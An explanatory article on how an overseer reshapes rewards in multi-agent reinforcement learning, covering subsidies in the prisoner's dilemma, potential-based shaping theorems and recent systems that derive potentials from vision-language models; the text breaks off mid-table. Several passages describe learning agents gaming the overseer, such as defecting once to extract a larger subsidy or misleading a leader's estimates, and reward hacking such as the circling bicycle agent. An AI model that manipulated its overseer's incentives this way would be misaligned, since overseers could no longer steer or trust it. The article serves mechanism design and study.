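# Reshaping the rewards of agents that adapt to the overseer

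## Games, learners and an overseer that adds rewards

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment, each with its own reward. If the agents learn, each adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that reward, which can leave them all worse off than if they had cooperated. An overseer observes the agents and adds to or subtracts from their rewards to improve their joint behaviour. Tolls, taxes and fines do the same to people and firms, and economists study how to choose such rules in the field of mechanism design. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the amount the overseer adds to an agent's reward at each step is called a shaping reward.

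An added reward changes what agents learn to do, but not always as the overseer intended. Agents that adapt to one another will in time also adapt to the overseer, and a rule that works on one kind of learner can fail on another.

### The game without the overseer

The base game is the game as the agents would face it without the overseer's rewards. Its general form is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953: a game with several states, in which the agents' joint action determines their rewards and the next state. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write it as

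$$M=(n,\,S,\,A_1,\dots,A_n,\,T,\,\gamma,\,R_1,\dots,R_n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ is the set of states and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, $R_i$ gives agent $i$'s reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, when there is only one agent, and a matrix game when there is only one state and one round.

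A policy, or strategy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability with which agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. An agent values policies by its discounted return, the expected sum of its rewards $r_{i,t}$ with later ones counting for less:

$$V_i(s,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r_{i,t}\Big)$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total. The discount factor can stand for impatience or for a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that John Nash pointed out this equivalence in comments on an early experiment.

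A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most against given policies $\pi_{-i}$ of all the others:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Sometimes one action is best whatever the others do. Writing $u_i$ for the payoff in a single round, the action $a_i$ is strictly dominant if

$$u_i(a_i,a_{-i})>u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\quad\text{for every other action } a_i' \text{ and every } a_{-i}$$

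In a Nash equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by deviating alone:

$$V_i(s,\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every } i,\ s \text{ and } \pi_i$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, interprets a Nash equilibrium in a way closer to practice, as a point where one more step of policy improvement by any single agent changes nothing. He adds that a single learner has one such stopping value, while several coupled learners may have many, with different returns.

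### A prisoner's dilemma and a subsidy

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which individually sensible choices produce a jointly bad result. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, and Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, both ran learning agents on the version with these payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

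| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, even though it gives the pair a total of 2 and mutual cooperation would give 6.

Formally, the overseer is a rule that maps its observation $o$ to one shaping reward per agent, $f(o)=(f_1,\dots,f_n)$. Agent $i$ then learns from $r_i+f_i$. Baumann and colleagues call the overseer the planning agent and let it change only the rewards, not the transition function.

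The simplest such rule pays a fixed subsidy $c$ for each act of cooperation. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + c | c |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Cooperation now dominates if $3+c>4$ and $c>1$, which with these payoffs both reduce to $c>1$. Baumann and colleagues call the gain from exploiting a cooperator greed (4 − 3) and the loss from being the only cooperator fear (1 − 0). To make cooperation dominant, a subsidy has to exceed the larger of the two. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 5, greed would be 2 and fear still 1. A subsidy of 1.5 would then make cooperation the best answer to a defector and defection the best answer to a cooperator, and the pure equilibria would be the two outcomes in which one agent exploits the other. An overseer that misjudges the base game can therefore replace mutual defection with exploitation.

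A subsidy of 1.1 costs the overseer 2.2 per round once both agents cooperate, or 22 over the whole game at $\gamma=0.9$. The payments never fall, because the overseer pays for every act of cooperation, even after cooperation has become routine. A fine of 1.1 for each defection creates the same difference between the two actions and costs nothing while nobody defects. Baumann and colleagues note that an overseer with no limit on its payments can always pay each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards, which gives everyone the same objective. This is more expensive, at 6 per round under mutual cooperation in this game, but the overseer doesn't need to know how large greed and fear are.

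### What each kind of learner takes as fixed

Whether agents find the dominant action, and whether they stop there, depends on what they treat as given while they learn. A naive learner treats everyone else, the overseer included, as part of a fixed environment. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) writes its step between episodes as an ascent on its own return, with learning rate $\alpha$ and policy parameters $\theta$:

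$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$$

Each of Baumann and colleagues' learners has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets its probability of cooperating to $p = e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$. In the subsidised one-round game, its gradient is $p(1-p)(c-1)$, so it moves towards cooperation when the subsidy $c$ is above 1 and towards defection when $c$ is below 1, whatever its partner does. At the same $p$, the gradient is a hundred times smaller with a subsidy of 1.01 than with a subsidy of 2.

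For a no-regret learner the fixed quantity is the record of what the others did. Its regret after $N$ rounds is the amount by which the best single action, played throughout against that record, would have beaten its actual play:

$$\text{Regret}_i(N)=\max_{a_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(u_i(a_i',a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big)$$

The learner is no-regret if this sum divided by $N$ goes to zero. In the base game, cooperating forgoes exactly 1 per round, so regret equals the number of rounds in which the agent cooperated. Under the subsidy, regret equals $c-1$ times the number of rounds in which the agent defected, so a no-regret learner has to cooperate in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This case is easy because each game has a dominant action. In general, as Garrido-Merchán explains, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is larger than the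 set of Nash equilibria. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) uses the no-regret property to steer such learners to a chosen equilibrium with payments that vanish on average.

A far-sighted agent considers how its present behaviour affects both the others' behaviour and the rewards it will be offered later. Suppose the overseer starts with a subsidy of 1.1 and permanently raises an agent's subsidy to 2 if it defects, taking the defection as evidence that 1.1 was too little. With a partner who always cooperates, an agent earns 4.1 per round by cooperating throughout. If it defects only in the first round, it earns 4 in that round and 5 in each later one. At $\gamma=0.9$, cooperating throughout is worth 41 and defecting once is worth 49. A far-sighted agent therefore defects once, whereas a naive learner cooperates because it compares only 4.1 with 4. Under the regret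 formula, that defection is a loss of 0.1, because the formula takes the later payments as given and omits the defection's effect on them. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) describes the same tactic in a related setting, where a learning follower could deliberately reject offers so that the leader improves them.

### Leader and follower

In a game with a leader and a follower, the leader fixes a strategy first and the follower responds to it as best it can. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The leader chooses

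$$\pi_L^*\in\arg\max_{\pi_L} V_L\big(\pi_L,\,BR_F(\pi_L)\big)$$

where $L$ is the leader and $F$ the follower, and ties between the follower's best responses go, by the usual convention, in the leader's favour. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) treats the version for stochastic games with one leader and one or more followers, which is the position of an overseer that commits to a reward rule.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains nothing by moving first, because the follower defects against any commitment. Moving first helps when the game repeats and the leader's strategy reacts to the follower, as tit-for-tat does by repeating the other agent's previous move. At $\gamma=0.9$, a follower facing tit-for-tat earns 30 by always cooperating, 13 by always defecting, and about 21 by alternating between the two, starting with defection. Babes and colleagues paired fixed strategies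 with a Q-learner, a standard naive learner that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Their Q-learner saw only the last round's moves. Over the last 5,000 of 40,000 rounds, tit-for-tat averaged about 2.93 per round, close to the 3 of full cooperation. A strategy that always cooperated averaged about 0.1, because the Q-learner learned to exploit it. Always cooperating is also a commitment, but unlike tit-for-tat it doesn't make the follower's reward depend on the follower's own conduct.

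The overseer's subsidy creates that dependence directly. If the overseer values the agents' base rewards minus what it pays out, mutual cooperation is worth $6-2c$ to it and mutual defection 2. It wants $c$ to be as low as possible, and the lowest value that can work is 1. At $c=1$, however, both actions give an agent the same reward, so every combination of actions is an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in another small game, where the leader's best commitment leaves the follower indifferent. Learners won't necessarily break ties in the overseer's favour, so a usable subsidy must exceed 1 by some margin.

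### Three questions for the designer

A designer has to know whether the added rewards change the set of equilibria, which equilibrium the learners reach, and whether they stay there once they understand the overseer. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

A subsidy above 1 replaces the only equilibrium of the one-round game with another. A subsidy of 0.9 leaves the equilibrium unchanged, although the overseer still pays it whenever an agent happens to cooperate. In a traffic example from Garrido-Merchán, one road always takes time 1, and a second takes a time equal to the share of drivers on it. All drivers choose the second, so the average time is 1. A toll equal to the congestion on that road moves half of them to the first and lowers the average to 0.75. By contrast, shaping rewards built from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, leave the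 equilibria unchanged and can speed up learning. A change that depends on payments ends when the payments stop. In experiments in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), two learners came to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma under a planning agent, but one or both went back to defecting after the experimenter switched the planning agent off.

When the base game is repeated, it has more than one equilibrium even without an overseer. Babes and colleagues checked all sixteen deterministic strategies that remember one round and found three that are in equilibrium with a copy of themselves after every possible history. One always defects. Another, grim, cooperates until either agent has defected. The third, Pavlov, cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round, and it earned by far the most. Theory alone doesn't determine which of the three equilibria two learners will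 reach, a problem known as equilibrium selection, and the outcome varies from run to run. When the experimenters paired two ordinary Q-learners, the median run averaged about 2.8 per round, while a quarter of the runs averaged 1.5 or less. A subsidy makes cooperation dominant in each single round, but sufficiently patient agents can still hold one another to other patterns by threatening to defect, so more than one equilibrium can remain.

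The third question arises when the overseer's payments depend on what the agents have done. Such an overseer has a state, such as its current subsidy or its estimate of what the agents want, which the agents' actions can change. To the agents, it is another player that behaves in regular ways. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, analyse a leader who does not know a follower's private type, a number that enters both players' cost functions. She estimates it from noisy observations of his past actions and uses the estimate in her incentive rule. A myopic follower simply responds to her current estimate. A far-sighted follower who knows how she learns can deviate from that response to shift her later estimates, accepting a worse immediate outcome. Unless his true type is zero, he wants her estimate to differ from it, so he has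 a lasting motive to mislead her.

An agent can learn to game the overseer without a theory of how the overseer works. Suppose a Q-learner faces the overseer that raises the subsidy from 1.1 to 2 after a defection, and the current subsidy is part of the state it sees. Over many runs that each start at 1.1, it can learn by trial and error that one early defection increases its total reward. It is still a naive learner, because it treats the overseer's rule as a fixed part of its environment. Agents built for opponent shaping, such as the one in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), go further and choose their behaviour for its effect on how other learners will update.

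Relative speed also matters. Babes and colleagues report that an agent they had designed to lead a Q-learner ended up following it when the Q-learner learned too slowly. An overseer that revises the rewards it adds faster than the agents revise their policies risks the same reversal, because it responds to policies the agents have in effect already committed to. Such an overseer has to be judged over the learning process, treated as a longer game whose moves are whole episodes and whose state includes what every agent and the overseer have learned so far. Mutual cooperation can be the dominant choice in every round of the game with added rewards and still not be the best policy in the longer game, as the agent with 49 instead of 41 shows.

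## Adding rewards without changing the equilibria

Agents often learn slowly because a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. In a football game that rewards only goals, an agent has to work out which of many earlier moves helped. An overseer that is content with the agents' goals may want to give them earlier feedback and change nothing else, but agents can come to pursue the feedback for its own sake. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added rewards and proved that a different form is safe for a single agent.

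Klassen (2016), in seminar slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle example to illustrate the problem. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a simplified version, the states form a line with the goal at one end, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the overseer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this pair of steps until it has earned more than the reward for reaching the goal.

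### Paying for changes in potential

The safe form uses a potential function, whose value in state $s$ is $\Phi(s)$. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the overseer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. In effect, the overseer pays the agent the discounted potential of the state it enters and collects the potential of the state it leaves. If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 from each state to the next, a step forward earns 3 extra and a step back loses 3. The round trip then costs 2, as it did without the overseer.

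The same cancellation occurs on every path. Suppose the agents pass through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards for the first three steps are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way, so the sum telescopes. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

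$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The final state's term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. (Episodes that end after finitely many steps need a condition on the terminal state, which the next section discusses.) Writing $U_i$ for agent $i$'s discounted base rewards along the path, its return with shaping is

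$$U_i^{\Phi}=U_i-\Phi(s_0)$$

The correction depends only on where the path began, so the difference in return between any two paths from the same start is unchanged. Because this holds for every path, it also holds for the average over paths when policies or transitions are random.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how such payments differ from a subsidy. Take the previous round's moves as the state, and let the overseer assign a potential of 10 to mutual cooperation and 0 to everything else. At $\gamma=0.9$, each agent receives:

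| | Both cooperate this round | Anything else this round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated last round | −1 | −10 |
| Anything else last round | 9 | 0 |

The first round of mutual cooperation gives each agent an extra 9, far more than the subsidy of 1.1 that made cooperation dominant. If cooperation then continues for ever, each agent loses 1 in every later round, and these losses, discounted to the start, total 9. If cooperation breaks down, each agent loses 10 in that round, which offsets the rest of the initial gain at once. When the starting potential is 0, the discounted gains and losses always sum to zero. The overseer therefore adds no reward overall, unlike with the subsidy, and the return from permanent defection is unchanged.

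Klassen points out that the shift applies to the value of every policy, optimal or not:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s)$$

A policy whose return is 0.5 below the best possible with shaping is also 0.5 below the best possible without it. An overseer can therefore stop training once the policy is good enough, even if it isn't optimal.

### From one agent to several

With several agents, the overseer has to preserve the Nash equilibria instead of a single agent's optimal policies. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the argument by holding the policies of all agents but one fixed. The remaining agent compares its own policies by their returns, and shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from each of them. Its best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria:

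$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ge V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\iff V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)-\Phi_i(s_0)\ge V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)-\Phi_i(s_0)$$

The overseer can shape the rewards of one agent, several or all of them. An agent without shaping rewards keeps its original reward function, so its equilibrium condition doesn't change either.

Lu and colleagues reached the same result in a different way, with a separate potential $\Phi_i$ for each agent. They treat each state as a matrix game. Agent $i$'s entry for a joint action is the long-run value it expects if the agents take that action now and follow the equilibrium afterwards. Shaping lowers all of agent $i$'s entries in state $s$ by $\Phi_i(s)$. Because this reduction doesn't depend on anyone's action, each matrix game keeps the same equilibrium. An overseer can therefore use different potentials to guide a goalkeeper and a forward.

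The theorem applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. For example, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and no choice of potentials will remove it. An overseer that wants to change the equilibria needs to add a different kind of reward.

The overseer still has to choose a useful potential within the safe form. Ng and colleagues proposed using an approximation of the optimal value function $V^*$. If $\Phi$ equals $V^*$ exactly, every state's optimal value under the shaped rewards is zero, and the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. In one of their grid worlds, every step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. Such potentials substantially reduced learning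 time.

Lu and colleagues derived the corresponding result for games. If $\Phi_i$ equals agent $i$'s equilibrium value function, the immediate reward plus the shaping reward is enough to evaluate a joint action. They add that an overseer without a model of the environment can only approximate this function. If a game has several equilibria, each can give the agent a different value function, so the overseer has to decide which equilibrium's values to use. The theorem guarantees that this choice won't eliminate the other equilibria.

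### Why other forms can change the equilibria

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. For any shaping rule that isn't potential-based, they construct a stochastic game in which the rule changes the equilibrium. Three states are enough. In $s_1$, agent 1 chooses between going straight to $s_3$ and going through $s_2$. From $s_2$ everyone moves to $s_3$ and stays there, and the other agents' actions have no effect. Suppose that the overseer pays nothing for staying in $s_3$. The detour then earns agent 1 more in shaping rewards than the direct route by

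$$\Delta=F(s_1,s_2)+\gamma F(s_2,s_3)-F(s_1,s_3)$$

If $F$ is potential-based, $\Delta$ is zero, because the total added reward depends only on where the path begins and ends. Conversely, if $\Delta$ is zero for every $s_1$ and $s_2$, then $F$ has the potential form with $\Phi(s)=-F(s,s_3)$. Any other $F$ therefore favours or penalises some detour.

The base reward completes the construction. It is $\Delta/2$ for going straight from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and zero everywhere else, which gives agent 1 these values:

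| Route | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to $s_3$ | $\Delta/2$ | $F(s_1,s_3)+\Delta/2$ |
| Through $s_2$ | $0$ | $F(s_1,s_3)+\Delta$ |

If $\Delta$ is positive, the direct route is better by $\Delta/2$ without the overseer and worse by $\Delta/2$ with it. If $\Delta$ is negative, the reverse holds. For instance, a bonus of 1 for entering $s_2$ makes $\Delta$ equal to 1. The direct route yields 0.5 in the base game, so agent 1 gives it up to get the bonus.

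The construction works because the base reward is chosen to suit the rule. If the direct route had a reward of 2, a bonus of 1 would not change agent 1's choice. When $\Delta$ is positive, the bonus reverses the choice only if the direct route's advantage in the base game is between 0 and $\Delta$. The theorem therefore shows that every other form of shaping changes the equilibria of some game, which is a much weaker result than changing those of every game. For example, a subsidy of 0.9 for cooperation isn't potential-based, yet it leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Ng and colleagues attach the same qualification to their single-agent result, which holds "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process.

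An overseer that knows the base rewards well enough to bound the gaps between good and bad actions can add small bonuses of any form without reversing a choice. Otherwise, only potential-based bonuses are safe in every case.

### One-shot games

In a game with a single state, $s'$ always equals $s$, and the shaping reward is $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s)$ in every round. An agent receives this constant whatever it does, so it provides no guidance. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, examined which other changes to a one-shot game are safe. He considered transformations that work player by player and strategy by strategy: the new payoff to player $i$ in an outcome can depend on the identity of the player, on the outcome, and on that player's old payoff there. He proved that only positive affine transformations preserve the Nash equilibria of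 every game with the given players and strategies. They have the form

$$u_i'(a_i,a_{-i})=\alpha_i\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i})+c_i(a_{-i}),\qquad \alpha_i>0$$

The overseer may multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, and it may add an amount that depends only on the other players' actions.

If the overseer in the prisoner's dilemma pays each agent 1.1 whenever the other cooperates, an agent facing a cooperator earns 4.1 by cooperating and 5.1 by defecting, so defecting still earns 1 more. The overseer has raised both agents' payoffs without giving either a reason to cooperate. The earlier subsidy worked because it depended on the agent's own action.

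The proof starts with games in which every player except $i$ receives a constant payoff. The other players are then indifferent between their strategies, so the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which player $i$ plays a best response. A transformation that preserves all equilibria must therefore preserve all of player $i$'s best responses. If the transformation treated two of player $i$'s own strategies differently, it could change which of them is the best response in some game, so it can depend only on the other players' strategies.

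Tewolde shows that the remaining function must be strictly increasing and must turn equal differences between payoffs into equal differences. If the step from 0 to 1 became larger than the step from 5 to 6, some gamble between outcomes would change its rank. A function with both properties is a straight line.

Like the three-state construction, this theorem concerns transformations that have to work for every game. It also does not cover changes that mix the players' payoffs, such as Baumann and colleagues' scheme of giving each agent the sum of the others' rewards, which makes cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma.

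### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria alone, its influence must lie in how the agents get there. For Q-learners, the influence has an exact description. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, a Q-learner adjusts its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of that action's long-run value by a learning rate $\alpha$ times the error

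$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One starts from estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives none. Let $D(s,a)$ be the total change in an estimate since the start, and suppose that the changes have been the same for both learners so far. The error of the learner without shaping is

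$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q_0(s',a')+\Phi(s')+D(s',a')\big)-Q_0(s,a)-\Phi(s)-D(s,a)$$

$\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, so we can move it outside the maximum. The two potential terms then add up to $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the shaping reward that the other learner receives. The errors are therefore equal, and so are the next changes. Both learners start with $D=0$, so by induction they make the same updates as long as they have the same experiences.

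Their estimates still differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. A learner that chooses actions according to the differences between its estimates therefore acts with the same probabilities either way. The usual exploration rules do this, including the one that takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence holds for each agent in a group of Q-learners, so replacing one agent's shaping with the matching starting values doesn't affect the others.

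Shaping therefore works like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which later experience corrects. Wiewiora notes that when the starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal at all. When they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is polynomial, because the learner keeps trying options whose values it has not yet lowered.

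With a single learner that keeps exploring, the potential affects only how long it takes to reach an optimal policy. With several learners, the set of equilibria stays the same, but the potential can determine which one they reach, for better or worse. Devlin and Kudenko confirmed this effect on equilibrium selection in a coordination game.

Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly where the states are discrete, since this is simpler than adding shaping rewards. An overseer that doesn't control the agents' internal estimates can't set them. Starting values are also hard to set in large environments, where a learner stores its estimates in a general function, such as a neural network, instead of a table.

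### Potentials that change during learning

An overseer will often want to revise its potentials as it learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it can do so without changing the equilibria. If the agent arrived in $s$ at time $t$ and arrives in $s'$ at time $t'$, the shaping reward is

$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

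The first two steps now contribute

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1,t_1)-\Phi(s_0,t_0)+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2,t_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1,t_1)$$

The potential of $s_1$ appears once when the agent enters the state and once when it leaves, both times with its value at $t_1$, so it cancels as before. The return shifts by $-\Phi(s_0,t_0)$. In any state, the current potential shifts the long-run value of every action by the same amount, so best responses stay the same.

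The cancellation requires the overseer to store a state's potential when the agent enters the state and to use that stored number when the agent leaves. Suppose a state has potential 10 when the agent enters, and the overseer then lowers it to 4. With the stored value, the overseer adds 10 to the agent's reward and later subtracts 10, both discounted to the same moment. If it looks up the new value instead, it subtracts only 4, and the agent gains 6. The total added reward then depends on which states the agent visited and when, so the equilibria are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. This mistake is easy to make in a program, by calling the latest potential function for both states.

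The proof places no limit on how much or how often the potentials change, although earlier work had suggested that an agent could settle only after its potentials had. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a Q-learner in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one condition, the overseer drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state the agent entered. In another, it drew potentials that tended to reward moving away from the goal. The potentials never settled in either condition, but the agents still learned the 41-step route in 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each. They took longer than agents without shaping, as expected from potentials that carry no useful information. Potentials that respond to the agents' past behaviour pose a separate problem, because what an agent does in one episode can then affect the starting potential of the next.

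However, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting starting values when the potentials change. Suppose that the potential of $s'$ has risen by 10 since learning began. If a learner with shaping takes action $a$ in $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the larger reward raises its estimate for $a$ by an extra $\alpha\gamma\cdot 10$, or 0.9 with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The estimates for the other actions in $s$ don't change, so the ranking of the actions can. A learner that began with the old potentials as starting values doesn't get this increase, and resetting its estimates would erase what it had learned. The difference in behaviour is temporary with one agent, but it can lead several agents to a different equilibrium. An overseer can therefore influence exploration throughout learning by changing the potentials, but not by setting starting values.

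### Potentials from vision-language models

Designers used to write potentials by hand, using measures such as distance to a goal. Recent systems obtain them from large pretrained models and rely on these theorems to limit the damage from a model's errors. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams in a simulated eleven-a-side football game that rewarded only goals. They turned each state into an image and used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to compare it with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". States that matched the instruction more closely received a higher potential. Training lasted 300 epochs, and every 50 epochs a larger vision-language model processed a replay and selected the next instruction from a prepared list.

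On the hard version of the game, the resulting teams won far more often than teams trained by standard methods, which tended to settle on having one player dribble while the rest wandered off. A fixed instruction also affected how teams played, with those told to attack taking more shots. Ma and colleagues want policies that match human common sense, but they also prove that their shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, so the instruction cannot make attractive football worth more than winning. It can only direct exploration, which matters here because the game is too large for the learners to search thoroughly. Fully trained learners in a game with a single equilibrium would play the same way under every instruction.

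*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials that change at every step. It is designed for teams of robots that receive a common reward and can't easily tell which of them earned it. At each step, a multimodal model compares the robots' camera views in pairs and estimates which robot contributed more. A statistical model converts these comparisons into one score per robot, and the scores are rescaled to sum to 1 and used as the potentials. Because the scores change during training, the method relies on the theorem for time-varying potentials. It meets the theorem's condition because the score it subtracts is the one computed at the time of the visit.

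In three simulated tasks, the robots succeeded in roughly half to two-thirds of attempts, while every established method tested against them succeeded in less than half. The two best multimodal models agreed with a hand-written measure of contribution in just over 70% of comparisons, so the potentials were often wrong. The theorem prevents such errors from changing the equilibria, but they can still slow learning. Performance was lower and fluctuated widely on the three tasks when the designers asked the model for direct scores instead of comparisons and used those scores as potentials. Wang and colleagues also state that their guarantee assumes stationary transitions, but each robot's environment keeps changing while its teammates are learning. The equilibrium theorem holds the other policies fixed, so it identifies where learning can converge but does not guarantee that it will.

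A third system, *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), does not use the potential form. It trains a network to produce frequent rewards that rank whole trajectories in the same order as the base game's rare rewards. Abboud and Gal prove that if the order is the same for every pair of trajectories, each agent keeps its best responses to fixed policies of the others, so the game keeps its Nash equilibria. This is consistent with the necessity theorem, which applies to rules that must be safe in every game. The network in *ARMS* derives its rewards from the particular base game.

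Unlike potential-based shaping, this method assumes that transitions are deterministic. Suppose that three trajectories earn 10, 4 and 0 in the base game and 10, 6 and 0 from the network. The order is the same, but a random transition could lead to the best or the worst trajectory with equal probability, which is worth 5 on average. That is better than the middle trajectory in the base game but worse under the network's rewards. Other agents that randomise their actions introduce the same kind of chance.

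In experiments on finding paths through a grid, Abboud and Gal found that the learned rewards reduced the experience agents needed, including when there were fewer rewards and more agents. They also observed a failure that resembles the circling bicycle. When the agents explored too little, the network learned from their repetitive movements and began to reinforce those movements, and the agents oscillated. More exploration reduced the problem.

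## Checking whether the guarantee applies

Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria only under conditions that real training runs often don't meet. Even when the conditions hold, the agents may reach a worse equilibrium than they would have without shaping. The table lists six problems to check for, all of which concern the base game, since the theorem doesn't cover the game over learning.

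| Problem | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The potential affects which equilibrium the agents reach | Different runs settle on different stable outcomes, in proportions that depend on the potential | Count the outcomes over many runs, with and without shaping |
| The last state of an episode has a non-zero potential | Agents prefer to end episodes in high-potential states | Add up each episode's discounted shaping rewards and compare the sum with $-\Phi(s_0)$ |
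| The overseer and the agents use different discount factors | Agents linger in high-potential states | Compute that sum with the agents' own discount factor |
| The agents are neural networks | Adding a constant to every potential changes the results | Repeat the training with shifted potentials |
| The agents see only part of the state | Agents go round in loops | Train some agents with a wider view |
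| Training stops early | Rewards level off while the task remains undone | Measure the task directly and extend some runs |

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the effect on equilibrium selection with a coordination game by Craig Boutilier. Two agents each choose between actions $a$ and $b$. In the first state, $s_1$, only agent 1's choice matters: $a$ leads to $s_2$ and $b$ leads to $s_3$. In $s_2$ the agents have to choose the same action. The possible outcomes are:

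| Path | What happens | Payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1, s_2, s_4$ | The agents match | 10 | Yes |
| $s_1, s_2, s_5$ | The agents mismatch | −10 | No |
| $s_1, s_3, s_6$ | Agent 1 plays safe | 9 | Yes |

Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can switch to the safe path. Matching is the best outcome, but it is hard to learn. If the agents match with probability $p$, going to $s_2$ has an expected reward of $10p-10(1-p)$, which exceeds the safe path's 9 only when $p$ is above 0.95. A partner that knows the right action but explores by acting at random 10% of the time still mismatches 5% of the time, which cancels the advantage over the safe path.

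Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners with $\gamma=1$, in 100 runs of 100,000 episodes for each kind of shaping:

| Shaping | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Good potential | 5 for $s_1$, 10 for $s_2$, 15 for $s_4$ | Best equilibrium 100% of the time |
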